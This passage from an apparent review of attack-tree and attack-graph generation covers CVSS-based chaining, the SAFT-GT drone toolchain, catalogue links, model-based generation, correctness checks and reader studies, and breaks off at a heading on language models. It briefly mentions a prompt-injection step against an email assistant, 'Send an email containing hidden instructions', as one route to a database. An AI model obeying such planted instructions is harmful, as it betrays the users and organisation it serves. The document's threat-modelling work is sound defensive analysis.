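In FIRST's example, the chain is more severe than either flaw, but the mean of their scores doesn't reflect this. For libx11, FIRST's method gives the same score as the second flaw alone, which is another sign that the first step adds nothing. The Broadcom flaws have the same score and vector, so the paper's demonstration can't show whether averaging is a good rule.

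For chains of three or more flaws, the mean can also depend on how the program groups them. With scores of 9, 9 and 3, the mean of all three is 7. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 6, while starting with the last two gives 7.5. The mean therefore fails Mauw and Oostdijk's condition that grouping should not change the result.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, objects more generally to arithmetic on CVSS data. The elements of a vector are rankings, so it sees no justification for combining them mathematically, even in the official formula for a single flaw. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EPSS also states that CVSS can't combine the scores of several vulnerabilities, which seems to rule out averaging them.

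A severity score is weak evidence of how likely an attack is, whatever method produces it. Of the two integer overflows in libx11, the less severe has the higher EPSS value. FIRST plotted EPSS against CVSS for the flaws known in May 2021 and found only some correlation. Few flaws of any severity were more likely than not to be exploited. A team that patched products in order of the generator's mean scores would prioritize damage and ease of access without knowing whether anyone was likely to attempt the chain.

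### Must the attacker take every step?

Pekaric and colleagues define a SAND gate as requiring its steps in order from left to right, as Jhawar and colleagues do. But when they discuss the Broadcom chain, they say that an attacker can exploit the two flaws in sequence or either one alone. Under this second reading, SAND(x, y) means OR(x, y, SAND(x, y)), where the inner SAND has the first meaning, and the chain is never a minimal attack because either step is enough.

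The two readings give different results. If the steps cost 20 and 30, the cheapest attack costs 50 under the usual definition and 20 under the second reading. If each step independently succeeds with probability 0.5, the attack succeeds with probability 0.25 under the usual definition and 0.75 under the second reading. Standard analysis tools will apply the usual definition to these trees.

Pekaric and colleagues may have meant only that each flaw is also dangerous on its own, which is true of CVE-2019-9500 when the attacker controls the chip. The base trees already represent this, so the SAND gate can keep its usual meaning.

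### Attacks that cross products

The program looks for chains one product at a time, so it would never find the email company's route from the assistant through a laptop to the database server. Even with complete records for all three products, it would produce three separate sets of trees.

Pekaric and colleagues leave it partly to experts to combine the relevant fragments. In their view, fragments let analysts concentrate on particular libraries and severe flaws. They acknowledge that separately generated fragments can miss connections between flaws or suggest false ones, and expect expert review to reduce both errors. They also suggest using CAPEC, MITRE's catalogue of general attack patterns, to guide the combinations, and analysing the text of CVE descriptions to find chains across different software.

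Expert review is reasonable for a small system, but it brings back some of the manual work that generation was supposed to remove. Fifty fragments form 2,450 ordered pairs in which one might lead to the other. An attack pattern could greatly reduce the number of pairs to review. For example, a pattern for "send a malicious attachment from a trusted account" would direct the analyst to fragments that give control of an email sender and fragments for software that opens attachments. Pekaric and colleagues had not implemented such patterns.

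They say analysts would have to add attacks on an AI system's logic by hand. The program can handle flaws in the ordinary software around a model, such as the library that loads it, but has no source for a step like "Send an email containing hidden instructions". The language can represent that step because a CVE number is optional. An analyst could write it with a description and a measured probability, then join it to a generated fragment for the database software.

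### Later work on a drone

The same group has since built the generator into a larger toolchain called SAFT-GT. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, tested it on a quadcopter in their laboratory. An engineer first draws a fault tree by hand, such as one for the drone crashing into a person, and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. The engineer then states in CVSS notation what a flaw would have to do to cause each marked event. For example, losing the messages that steer the drone requires a flaw with a high impact on availability.

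The toolchain then lists the software on the drone's control computer, generates trees for that software's flaws, and attaches the trees that meet the requirement. One attached tree covers a flaw in Fast DDS, the computer's communication library, that lets an attacker flood a device with traffic. Comparing vectors field by field makes better use of CVSS data than averaging scores, because the vector records what a flaw does.

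The toolchain now links components in two ways. It records which components send messages to which, and treats a component as compromised if one that feeds it data is compromised. It also uses fragments that experts wrote by hand from ATT&CK descriptions. In one of them, corrupting any component of a platform corrupts the platform. These fragments connect a general event, such as a flooding attack, to a particular CVE.

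The 2026 paper also gives the first measurements for the generator. The toolchain found 265 software dependencies and 77 relevant flaws on the control computer, and produced 11 attack trees. Five of the trees, with 45 flaws, came from matching CPE names. The other six, with 32 flaws (about 42% of the total), came from searching CVE descriptions for the names of software that had no CPE match. Pekaric and colleagues note that text search is more likely to find flaws that don't apply, but they didn't check how many of the 32 were wrong matches.

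A full run took about 860 seconds, including 553 to generate the attack trees. The paper attributes most of this time to the text search in one passage, but in another it says that the search takes about three seconds and that the delay comes from NIST's web service. Attaching the attack trees to a fault tree took between 10 and 22 seconds, and calculating a result took less than four. The largest combined tree grew from 33 hand-drawn nodes to 1,845.

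The toolchain also uses EPSS, which the 2023 program left on the leaves. If $p$ is a flaw's EPSS value, SAFT-GT assumes that exploitation happens at a constant rate of

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{30} \text{ per day}$$

so that the probability of exploitation reaches $p$ after 30 days. The average wait is $1/\lambda$. For CVE-2019-9500, with an EPSS value of 0.00683, this is about 12 years, and for CVE-2019-9503, at 0.00155, about 53 years. If the second step can begin only after the first has happened, the average wait for the Broadcom chain is the sum, about 65 years.

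The sum is probably too high, because someone who attacks the driver remotely would exploit both flaws on the same day. The waits, like EPSS scores, also refer to attacks anywhere, not to this drone. Pekaric and colleagues advise against reading the results as predictions, and use them only to compare configurations or to see whether the risk has changed. But according to FIRST, EPSS doesn't account for a particular environment or its defences, so putting the control computer behind a firewall would not change the rates. FIRST publishes new scores every day, not once a year as the 2026 paper states, so a toolchain that refreshed them annually would miss most of the changes it was meant to detect.

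The 2026 paper changes the meaning of SAND again and uses it in two ways. In one part, SAND is a "simultaneous AND", whose events must all happen at the same time, and a separate gate, PAND, requires events to happen in order. In another part, SAND is a sequential gate. An analyst who combines fragments from the two papers would need to check what each gate means.

Pekaric and colleagues also held a two-hour workshop with seven researchers, most of them stronger in safety than in security. Six of the seven rated the generation of trees from CVE data as relevant or very relevant. Six were neutral on whether the overall approach was applicable. They had seen presentations but had not used the toolchain. One participant asked whether the generator produces any attack trees for a system whose components have no known CVEs. It does not, so someone would have to draw them by hand.

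## What other ways are there to generate attack trees and graphs?

A generator's starting material largely determines which attacks it can find. Konsta and colleagues sorted 20 papers on automatic generation into three overlapping groups. Model-driven methods use fixed rules to translate a description of the system into an attack tree or graph. Analysis-driven methods first analyse the description, using techniques such as Sheyner's model checking or MulVAL's deduction. Vulnerability-driven methods match known flaws or ready-made patterns to the system. Those patterns may come from a library of small trees, the links between public catalogues, or the wording of vulnerability records.

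### Attaching trees from a library

*Semi-automatically Augmenting Attack Trees using an Annotated Attack Tree Library* (Jhawar, Lounis and colleagues, 2018) proposes a compromise between drawing trees by hand, which is slow, and generating them entirely by program, which tends to produce large trees that people can't follow. Experts draw a first tree, a program extends it with trees from a library, and the experts correct the result. The last two steps are repeated until the experts are satisfied.

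The program has to work out which library trees fit which steps, and a label such as "Force restart of application" doesn't give it enough information. Each node therefore also has two logical statements. Its assumptions, $\varphi$, describe the conditions under which the step is feasible, such as the operating system. Its guarantees, $\psi$, describe what the attacker has achieved once the step succeeds. If $\Gamma$ is the set of known facts about the environment, the program may attach a library tree $\ell$ below a node $s$ when

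$$\mathrm{Attachable}(\ell, s, \Gamma) = [\Gamma, \varphi(s), \varphi(\ell) \nvdash \bot] \wedge [\Gamma, \psi(\ell) \vdash \psi(s)]$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "implies" and $\bot$ is a contradiction. The first condition is that the assumptions of the two trees must not contradict each other or the known facts. The second is that the library tree must achieve everything the step requires. For example, if a step requires the attacker to overwrite a file on a Unix machine, a flaw in a Windows library fails the first condition, and a Unix flaw that only crashes a program fails the second. The program attaches trees only to leaves and OR nodes, because the children of an AND node already achieve its goal together and another child would be redundant.

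Jhawar and colleagues built their library from 39,995 CVE records, covering 2013 to October 2017. They took the assumptions from the CPE data and the guarantees from the descriptions, many of which contain a sentence about what a flaw "allows" someone to do. A program that analyses grammar turned each such sentence into a subject, a verb and an object, for example "remote attacker, execute, arbitrary code". This worked reliably for 23,473 records (59%), each of which became a one-step tree.

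They then extended a tree for an attack pattern from CAPEC in which an application loads a file that the attacker has corrupted. The attacker either replaces the file and waits, or replaces it and forces a restart. Jhawar and colleagues ran the program four times and changed only the platforms that the steps assumed:

| Platform stated | Attached to "replace file" (first branch) | Attached to "replace file" (second branch) | Attached to "force restart" | Total |
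|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 182 | 202 |
| Any Cisco product | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Foreman, a server-management program | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Foreman or any Cisco product | 2 | 2 | 13 | 17 |

With the same library, naming one product as the platform removed 98% of the attachments. The tree went from being mostly a list of 182 ways to take over a computer to having three different flaws, which an analyst could check in an afternoon.

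However, the platform is stated separately for each step, and the test doesn't compare flaws attached to different children of an AND gate. In the last row, the second branch has 2 flaws for replacing the file and 13 for forcing the restart, which gives 26 pairs. Only $1 \times 11 + 1 \times 2 = 13$ of them pair flaws from the same vendor. The other 13 pair a Foreman flaw with a Cisco flaw, and corrupting a file on one machine doesn't help if the attacker restarts an application on another. The 11 Cisco pairs may have the same problem, since Cisco makes many products.

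The matching is also literal, so two actions match only if they have the same verb, nouns and adjectives. The restart step requires a flaw that lets a remote attacker execute an "arbitrary command", so the program would reject one that lets them execute "arbitrary code", although someone who can run any code can usually run commands. The total of 202 is therefore probably too low, even for the records the program could parse.

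### Following the links between catalogues

MITRE's catalogues refer to one another. CAPEC's *ATT&CK Related Patterns* collects the attack patterns that correspond to techniques in ATT&CK. Many patterns also list the CWE weakness types they exploit, so a program can start from an attacker's goal in ATT&CK and follow the links through CAPEC, CWE and CVE to a particular product version.

Falco (2018), in *Cybersecurity for urban critical infrastructure*, used catalogues of this kind to write rules for an AI planner and applied the planner to a city's CCTV system. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions and effects, then searches for sequences of actions that reach the goal. Falco estimates that there are hundreds of possible attacks on one system and thousands on a city, so the dissertation also develops a way to rank them by risk.

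Two other tools add a description of the defender's own system. *Attack Dynamics* (Sonmez, Hankin and Malacaria, 2022) combines the system's topology, meaning how its parts connect, with CAPEC, CWE and CVE. MITRE's *Critical Infrastructure Cyberspace Analysis Tool Capability Description* (2021) describes a program that combines a model of an organisation's infrastructure with ATT&CK and CVE, and generates scenarios in which a known threat actor attacks that infrastructure.

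The links between the catalogues mostly run in one direction. *Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses* (Hemberg, Kelly and colleagues, 2020) puts the catalogues into one graph database, BRON, in which a program can follow every link both ways. An analyst can therefore start from a goal, such as keeping a foothold in a network, or from a product, such as the company's web browser. *Automated attack tree generation and evaluation* (Nguyen, 2020) connects BRON to an attack planner to extend the planner's trees from general goals down to exploits for a specific version of an operating system.

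Many of the links are missing. In the 2020 data, 74% of ATT&CK techniques had no link to any attack pattern, and only 10% of attack patterns had links to both a technique and a weakness type. Hemberg and colleagues traced the ten flaws that the US government listed as most often exploited between 2016 and 2019, and could connect only four to any attacker goal. All four led to the same weakness type, the same 50 attack patterns, the same five techniques and the same three goals, so an analyst couldn't use the links to tell them apart. They could not tell whether a missing link means that no such attack exists or that nobody has recorded it. *Towards automation of threat modeling based on a semantic model* (2021) counted 157 links from ATT&CK to CAPEC but 148 from CAPEC to ATT&CK, so some links are recorded in only one of the two catalogues.

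Existing links can be misleading. One of Hemberg and colleagues' examples runs from the goal of keeping a foothold, to a technique for replacing the program files of Windows services, to a broad weakness type for permissions and access control, and then to a 2011 flaw in Chrome. They conclude that administrators with old versions of Chrome should watch for this kind of file replacement. But the Chrome flaw, which lets a web page inside a sandboxed frame close the surrounding page or send it to another address, has nothing to do with the files of Windows services. The path exists only because the technique and the flaw belong to the same broad category, and the fragment generator can join unrelated flaws in the same way. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (2025) reports one example for which BRON gave 84 techniques and a stricter method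 gave two.

A program can build attack trees from past attacks, without using weakness types. *How hard can it be?* automatically builds a tree for every campaign that ATT&CK records, from the techniques the attackers used for each goal. It also gives each technique a value, which is its share of all recorded technique uses for the same goal. If campaigns used techniques to steal credentials 40 times, and 8 of those uses were phishing, phishing gets 0.2. The value measures how popular a technique is. ATT&CK doesn't record how often techniques fail, so one with a value of 0.2 could work nearly every time or hardly ever.

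### Working from a model of the system

A program can also find attacks without any record of a flaw. Vigo, Nielson and Nielson's 2014 method, summarised by Konsta and colleagues, starts from a system described in a process calculus, a formal language for processes that exchange messages. The analyst picks a point in one process that an attacker should never reach, and the program works backwards from it to collect the messages that must arrive first.

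For instance, a bank's server might approve a payment after it receives a password and a one-time code, which can come by text message or from an app. The program would produce AND(password, OR(text, app)). If the password costs the attacker 10, the text code 40 and the app code 60, the cheapest attack costs 50. Vigo and colleagues applied the method to NemID, Denmark's former digital identity system. The analysis follows the structure of the description instead of listing every state, so it avoids the rapid growth in the number of states that slows down model checkers.

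The steps in such a tree have the form "gain control of this channel", so the tree covers flaws that nobody has found yet, but it doesn't explain how the attacker would gain control. The tree also depends on an accurate description. If the server has a forgotten test page that approves payments without a code, and the description omits it, the tree will too.

ATSyRA, by Pinchinat, Acher and Vojtisek, generates trees for break-ins at military buildings. The analyst describes the building, the attacker's abilities and the asset to protect, and the program uses model checking to build an attack graph of the routes to the asset. Pinchinat and colleagues consider a flat tree, with one OR gate and a branch for every route, useless in practice, though it would be easy to write from the graph. In Mauw and Oostdijk's terms, a flat tree and a well-organised one can have the same attack suite, so the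 difference matters only to readers. An expert therefore supplies high-level actions, such as "enter the archive room", and the smaller actions that make up each one, and ATSyRA uses these to group the routes.

Methods from the European TREsPASS project also model people. Their models are graphs of places, assets and actors, with rules about who may go where. An attacker may need one asset, such as an access card, to reach another, and the program builds the attack tree by joining the smaller trees for each asset.

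#### Templates for vehicles

Carmakers already have diagrams of the networks in their vehicles, and the road vehicle security standard ISO/SAE 21434 suggests attack trees as one way to judge how feasible an attack is. Bryans, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Template-Based Generation of Attack–Defence Trees for Automated Security Analysis*, generate trees from such a diagram and a library of templates:

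1. The program puts "Compromise" and the name of the target at the root, and adds the networks connected to the target as its children.
2. Below each network it adds the components on that network, then the other networks those components connect to, until it has covered everything within reach.
3. It looks for templates whose root has the same label as a node. An attack template becomes another way to achieve the node, and a defence template becomes a countermeasure.
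4. An analyst reviews the tree and adds whatever is missing.

The example is a self-driving car with cameras, radar, satellite positioning, a USB port, Bluetooth and a diagnostic port. For the on-board computer, the program produced a tree of 25 nodes from five templates. The USB branch ends in two concrete steps, getting access to the port and exploiting a flaw that USB devices can trigger. But Bluetooth, the camera, the lidar (a laser distance sensor), the radar, the satellite receiver and the engine controller appear only as single leaves such as "Compromise camera", because the library had no attack templates for them.

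The first two steps treat every connection as a way in, so the tree doesn't distinguish between a hijacked camera feeding false images to the on-board computer and an attacker controlling that computer. The search also skips components it has already visited, so it can miss a longer second route to the same component. This makes no difference in the example, where each component has only one route. In a car with a gateway between networks, the missing route could be the one without defences.

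### Extracting what each flaw needs and gives

The Broadcom WiFi chain showed that the dependency between two flaws may appear only in their written descriptions. Some programs therefore extract each flaw's preconditions and effects from the text. If the effect of one flaw satisfies a precondition of another, these programs join the two flaws, even in different products.

The simplest extraction method looks for keywords in vulnerability descriptions. "Remote attackers" suggests that network access is enough, "local users" that the attacker needs an account on the machine, and "gain privileges" that the effect is greater control. *CVE representation to build attack positions graphs* (2023) cites earlier work that used keywords and similar rules of thumb. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they fail when a description uses unexpected wording. Jhawar and colleagues' grammatical patterns failed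 for this reason on 41% of their records.

Classifiers can learn from vulnerability descriptions worded in many ways. *An Automated End-to-End Framework for Modeling Attacks* describes a sequence of four models, starting with a language model trained on NVD text. A neural network then picks out the relevant entities in a description, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) fills in missing details, and a fourth model generates a new interaction rule for MulVAL. This could extend MulVAL to types of flaw it had no rules for, such as information leaks. However, errors can accumulate across the models. If each model were independently right 95% of the time, the final rule would be right about 81% of the time.

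*AGBuilder* turns CVE descriptions into actions for a planner, much like Falco's, and uses the system's event logs to replace general terms with particular machines. When the system's vulnerabilities change, it can update the existing attack graph instead of building a new one.

### Effort, coverage and new flaws

No approach is best on every count, and most of the differences come down to who does the work and when.

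| Starting point | What people must supply | What it can cover | Size of the result | What happens when someone publishes a new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of trees | A first tree, with logical statements on its steps | Ways to carry out steps the analyst thought of | Small if the analyst names the products, otherwise large | It appears after someone rebuilds the library |
| Linked catalogues | Little for a list, a network map for a graph | Recorded techniques, including phishing and other attacks that need no software flaw | Large, because weakness types are broad | It appears once its record has a weakness type |
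| Model of the system | A detailed description of the system and the goal | Any route in the model, including through unknown flaws | Grows with the model | The tree doesn't change |
| Network diagram and templates | A diagram and a library of templates | Every connected component, but details only where a template exists | 25 nodes for one simplified car | It appears after someone writes a template |
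| Vulnerability descriptions | A list of software and a network map | Known flaws, chained across products | Grows with machines and flaws, as in a logical attack graph | It appears as soon as its description does |

Programs that read CVE descriptions should be least affected by NIST's decision to stop enriching most records, because the organisation that submits a CVE writes its description. But these programs still have to match each flaw to a product, and Jhawar and colleagues used CPE for that.

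Model-based methods need the most preparation. Konsta and colleagues note that the methods they call model-driven need something close to a threat model as input, which partly defeats the purpose of generating one. They also warn that generated trees may mean little to the people who use them. Trying several approaches on the same system would be a good way to choose between them, but only four of the 20 papers in their survey offered a working tool, and only two of those tools were open source.

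### Two machines, three flaws

*CVE representation to build attack positions graphs* has a small example that shows the differences. The first machine, m0, runs a version of the logging library Log4j with CVE-2021-44228, which allows remote code execution, and a management program with CVE-2021-38648, which lets an attacker gain higher privileges. The second machine, m1, has CVE-2022-36804, which lets an attacker run code remotely after logging in. Suppose the internet can reach only m0, m0 can reach m1, and the attacker wants to run code on m1.

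**Library.** The analyst might draw SAND(run code on m0, get an account on m1, run code on m1) and name the products on each machine. If the wording of the records matches the program's patterns, the program attaches the Log4j flaw to the first step and CVE-2022-36804 to the last. It attaches nothing to the middle step, so the analyst can see that this step needs more thought. The privilege flaw on m0 doesn't appear because no step requires it.

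**Linked catalogues.** BRON would give up to three separate paths, each leading from one flaw through its weakness type to general techniques. These paths don't show that m0 can reach m1, so a planner with a network map would have to put the flaws in order. But if the program worked down from the goal of stealing credentials, it would find techniques for getting the account on m1, which none of the three flaws provides.

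A program like Vigo and colleagues', which generates trees from a model of the system, would produce AND(control the connection from m0 to m1, have a valid login for m1), with no CVE numbers. The tree would stay the same after the administrators patched all three flaws, and it would still be correct, because another flaw or a dishonest employee could give an attacker the same access.

A tree built from templates would run from "Compromise m1" through the internal network to "Compromise m0" and the internet connection. A template for Log4j would add the details of the first attack. Without a template for stolen logins, it would look as if controlling m0 is enough to take over m1.

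**Vulnerability descriptions.** An accurate extraction would give the following:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | Network access to m0 | Code execution on m0 |
| CVE-2021-38648 | Code execution on m0 | Higher privileges on m0 |
| CVE-2022-36804 | Network access to m1 and a login there | Code execution on m1 |

The program would join the first flaw to the second and work out that an attacker on m0 can reach m1 over the network. The graph would stop there, because no flaw provides the login that the third flaw requires. To extend it, the program would need a rule that an attacker with high privileges on m0 can read any passwords saved there, and a record that someone had saved one. If the extraction missed the third flaw's login requirement, the graph would instead show a complete route from the internet to m1 that needs no password.

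## How can a generated attack tree be checked?

A generated attack tree can go wrong in at least four ways:

- It can contain an impossible attack, such as corrupting a file on a Foreman server and then restarting an application on a Cisco machine.
- It can leave out a route, as the email assistant's tree left out the one through an employee's laptop.
- A parent may not follow from its children. For example, the template-based tree for m0 and m1 made control of m0 look like enough to take over m1, although the attacker also needs a login there.
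- It can be too large or too oddly arranged to read, like the tree with 182 flaws attached to one step.

A tree is sound if every attack in it works in the system, and complete if it includes every attack that works. A sound and complete tree can still have a misleading label on an intermediate node, because its attack suite contains only the steps at the leaves. Mantel and Probst (2019) argue in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees* that the usual formal definitions also don't satisfactorily explain how the attacks relate to the goal at the root.

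### Comparing a tree with a model of the system

Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, check each parent node against its children. They model the system as a set of states with transitions between them, as in a state-based attack graph, and replace each node's text with a pair $\langle \iota, \gamma \rangle$, where $\iota$ describes the situation before the attack and $\gamma$ the situation the attacker wants to reach. Any path through the model from a state that fits $\iota$ to one that fits $\gamma$ achieves the goal.

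Their example is a burglar who wants to reach a safe in room 2 unseen. The burglar starts outside without keys. Door 1 leads into room 1 and door 2 leads from there into room 2, and both are locked. A camera in room 1 watches door 2, and room 2 has a window that may be open. In simplified form, the tree is:

- Reach room 2 unseen (OR)
  - Do so when the window is open at the start
  - Do so when the window is closed at the start (AND)
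    - Switch off the camera
    - Reach room 2 through the doors (SAND)
      - Unlock door 1
      - Unlock door 2
      - Enter room 2

Let $P$ be the set of paths that achieve the parent's goal, and $R$ the set of paths that satisfy its children. For an OR gate, $R$ contains every path that achieves at least one child. For a SAND gate, a path must split into consecutive pieces, one achieving each child in order. For an AND gate, each child needs its own piece that achieves it, and the pieces together must cover the whole path, but they can overlap and come in any order.

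| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | $R \cap P \neq \emptyset$ | At least one way of satisfying the children achieves the parent |
| Under-Match | $R \subseteq P$ | Every way of satisfying the children achieves the parent |
| Over-Match | $R \supseteq P$ | Every way of achieving the parent satisfies the children |
| Match | $R = P$ | Both of the above |

The analyst first checks that the tree is admissible, meaning that at least one path achieves each goal and at least one path satisfies each gate. This removes impossible steps. The analyst then tests for Over-Match, which detects missing routes, and Under-Match, which detects parent goals that don't follow from their children.

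The burglar's tree has the Match property at the root, but the AND node has only Over-Match. A burglar who enters unseen through the doors must have switched off the camera, so every path that achieves the parent goal also satisfies the children. Some paths satisfy the children but not the parent, because the camera goal can start from any state. For example, the window might be open at first and close before the burglar enters through the doors, but the parent goal requires it to be closed from the start.

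That failure is a technicality, but the same loose AND gate could cause a serious error. If the model also let the burglar walk past the working camera into room 2, come back and switch the camera off, both children would be satisfied even though the camera had seen the burglar. An analyst could repair the node by making it a sequence in which the burglar enters room 1, switches off the camera, and then enters room 2 without having been seen.

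Audinot and colleagues show the opposite failure by adding a roof window to the building and changing both branches to assume it is closed. The root now has Under-Match but not Over-Match, because every attack in the tree still works but the tree leaves out the burglar who climbs in through the roof. If that climb costs 5 and the cheapest attack in the tree costs 20, the usual calculation gives a minimum cost of 20 instead of 5.

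Under-Match is enough for someone looking for a way to attack the system, since every attack in the tree is real. A defender needs Over-Match, which ensures that blocking the children also blocks the parent. Audinot and colleagues expect few hand-made trees to satisfy Match at every node. They treat Meet at every node as the minimum and advise choosing which stronger property to check based on the tree's purpose.

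How long the checks take depends on the gate. For OR and SAND, a program can decide all of them in time polynomial in the size of the model and the tree. For AND, admissibility and Meet are NP-complete and Under-Match is co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast for these checks. AND is harder because a program may have to consider many arrangements of the overlapping pieces. Ignoring ties, the starts and ends of two pieces can fall in 6 orders, and those of five pieces in 113,400. Most AND gates have few children, so the size of the model is likely to be a bigger obstacle. State-based models grow so quickly that even a polynomial-time check may take too long.

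The checks also need an accurate model. If whoever surveyed the building missed the roof window, a tree that omits the window could pass every test. The fragment generator has no model of the network to check its trees against. ATSyRA has one, and Pinchinat and her co-authors designed the checks partly for its next version.

### Choosing the shape and the labels

Trees with the same attacks can be easy or hard to read. Gadyatskaya and colleagues treat making a readable tree as an optimisation problem. Their program takes a list of attacks and a record of which goals each attack achieves, and tries to produce the smallest tree with the most precise labels.

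In their example, Eve wants to log in to a server that accepts Bob's password. She can wait for Bob to connect ($w$) and eavesdrop on his password ($e$), find the password by brute force ($b$), or use an exploit to create a new one ($x$). Each route ends with logging in ($l$). A flat tree with a branch for each attack has 11 nodes. Taking out the common last step, as in school algebra, reduces it to eight:

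$$wel + bl + xl = (we + b + x)\,l$$

A node's label is correct if every attack below it achieves the goal it describes, and optimal if no narrower label would also be correct. For a node that covers brute force and eavesdropping, the optimal label is "learn Bob's password". "Eavesdrop on Bob" is too narrow, and "learn somebody's password" is correct but broader than necessary. To find the label, the program records which facts about the system each step adds or removes, then keeps the changes that all the attacks below the node have in common.

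Gadyatskaya and colleagues proved that their algorithm always gives optimal labels. They couldn't guarantee the smallest tree because one stage, dividing the attacks into as few suitable groups as possible, is NP-hard. For that stage, the program uses a greedy method that adds attacks to a group as long as they fit.

When the program worked from a model of the server, it grouped brute force and eavesdropping under learning Bob's password. It put the exploit in a separate branch because the exploit makes the server accept Eve's own password. The model had no fact such as "Eve has a working password", which would have covered all three. How natural the labels are therefore depends on the facts an analyst puts in the model.

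The trees generated from such a model also contain no AND gates, because each attack is a single sequence of events. If five steps can happen in any order, the attacks can include 120 sequences that a person would draw as one AND gate. Gadyatskaya and colleagues demonstrated the method only on the three attacks against the server. They did not test whether smaller trees with narrower labels are easier to understand, and left that to future work.

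### Measuring the distance between two trees

When researchers have no model of the system, they often compare a generated tree with one that experts drew. *SynAT* (2026), for example, evaluates trees built from online discussions by measuring the proportion of words that differ between nodes in the same position and the proportion of edges and gates that someone would have to edit to obtain the experts' tree.

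Comparing the words in two labels directly is unreliable. For example, "door open" and "open door" have a similarity of 0 when compared letter by letter, according to *Attack Tree Distance* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025), which was posted as an incomplete draft. Schiele and Gadyatskaya instead use language models to convert each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which raises the similarity to 0.99. They count two labels as the same if their similarity exceeds a threshold, and their results suggest setting it between 0.6 and 0.8.

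No threshold in that range works well for all the paper's examples. At 0.7, "break open safe" matches "break open door" (0.79), although a safe and a door are different targets, and "obtain personal data" doesn't match "gather private info" (0.55).

Schiele and Gadyatskaya tested four measures on small changes to a seven-node tree, OR(OR(A, B), AND(C, D)). Label distance compares only the text of the nodes. Tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Radical distance splits each tree into parents with their immediate children and compares these pieces. Multiset distance compares the attack suites. Some of the results were:

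| Change | Expected | Label | Tree edit | Radical | Multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the children | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the AND and OR gates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Rename the root | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remove a node between root and leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Move a leaf up one level | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The expected values are the researchers' own judgement of what a practitioner would say. No measure matched these values on all 12 changes. Label, tree edit and radical distance each differed on four, and multiset distance on seven.

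The expected values themselves are questionable for security work. In the original tree, the attacks are A alone, B alone, and C with D. After the swap, they are A with B, C alone, and D alone, so none of the original attacks remains. Yet the expected distance is 1, the same as for adding a leaf. Moving the leaf changes no attacks, so the multiset distance of 0 is defensible. A distance of 0 is much less defensible for renaming the root, because the tree then describes a different goal.

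The larger problem is that a reference tree shows only what its author thought of, at the level of detail the author chose, so distance from it measures agreement with the author rather than correctness. If experts drew the email assistant's tree but missed a real route through the laptop, a generator that found the route would score worse than one that also missed it, because the extra nodes would increase its distance from the reference. Scores for trees written by language models have the same weakness when they depend on a reference.

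*Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* (2024) shows that a tree can differ from its reference and still be useful. The researchers simulated attackers following a published tree for bypassing 802.1X, a network access control standard, and tried to reconstruct the tree from the recorded steps. None of the results matched the original, but the trees reconstructed from two skilled attackers' steps each accurately summarised one of its two main branches. Random or uninformed attackers left so much noise in the records that the resulting trees could be barely usable.

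The distance between attack trees is more informative when several people have drawn one for the same system. In Schiele and Gadyatskaya's study, 39 students each drew a tree from the same written scenario. With thresholds below about 0.7, their trees differed by less than 10% on average on every measure except tree edit distance, which also counts differences in order. Such variation gives a baseline for judging a generated tree. However, the scenario almost determined the tree, so people who had to find the attacks themselves would probably differ more.

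### Experiments with readers

A correct tree is useful only if people understand it. *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) summarises an experiment in which Lallie and colleagues compared attack graphs with fault trees, using 63 participants. The attack graphs were more effective, especially for participants with a computer science background. For the others, the advantage was small and not statistically significant.

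Schiele and Gadyatskaya's experiment in that paper was less favourable to attack graphs. After a two-hour lecture, 38 students with little technical background drew models of three real incidents, at Revolut, 23andMe and Dropbox. Each student used attack-defence trees for one incident, attack graphs for another, and CORAS, a diagram language with symbols for threats, vulnerabilities and assets, for the third. The three methods were statistically equivalent on eight of ten measures, including the time students took and how well the diagrams conveyed the attack. But students rated attack graphs less useful, and they broke the rules for constructing attack graphs more often than those for CORAS. Some seemed to confuse attack graphs with attack-defence trees.

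The two experiments don't necessarily conflict, because fault trees differ from attack-defence trees and reading a diagram is a different task from drawing one. The students also had dedicated drawing programs for the trees and CORAS but not for attack graphs, which may explain the lower ratings.

Other studies suggest that people without much training can use attack trees. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) tested 25 people after a training video, partly by asking whether statements about pieces of a tree were true. It found that participants accepted the trees, and a later repeat with 49 people found the same. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) studied 102 participants and found similar levels of acceptance among those with strong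 and limited technical backgrounds. Acceptance includes how useful and easy people find a method, but it doesn't show that they make good decisions with it.

Katsikeas and colleagues made the most direct comparison between generated and hand-made models. According to Schiele and Gadyatskaya, they found that computer-generated attack graphs were more effective than graphs made by domain experts. This is encouraging for generators, but it is not evidence about the trees that other programs produce.

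There is little evidence that attack trees or graphs improve security decisions in practice. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that using some threat model matters more than which one, but their experiment had no group working without a model, so it can't show that using one helps. The administrators who used MulVAL made real patching decisions, but no comparison group worked only from the scanner's list. A stronger test would give two teams the same system and patching budget, provide only one with a generated graph, and then have penetration testers count the attacks that still worked.

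## How well do language models build attack trees and attack graphs?

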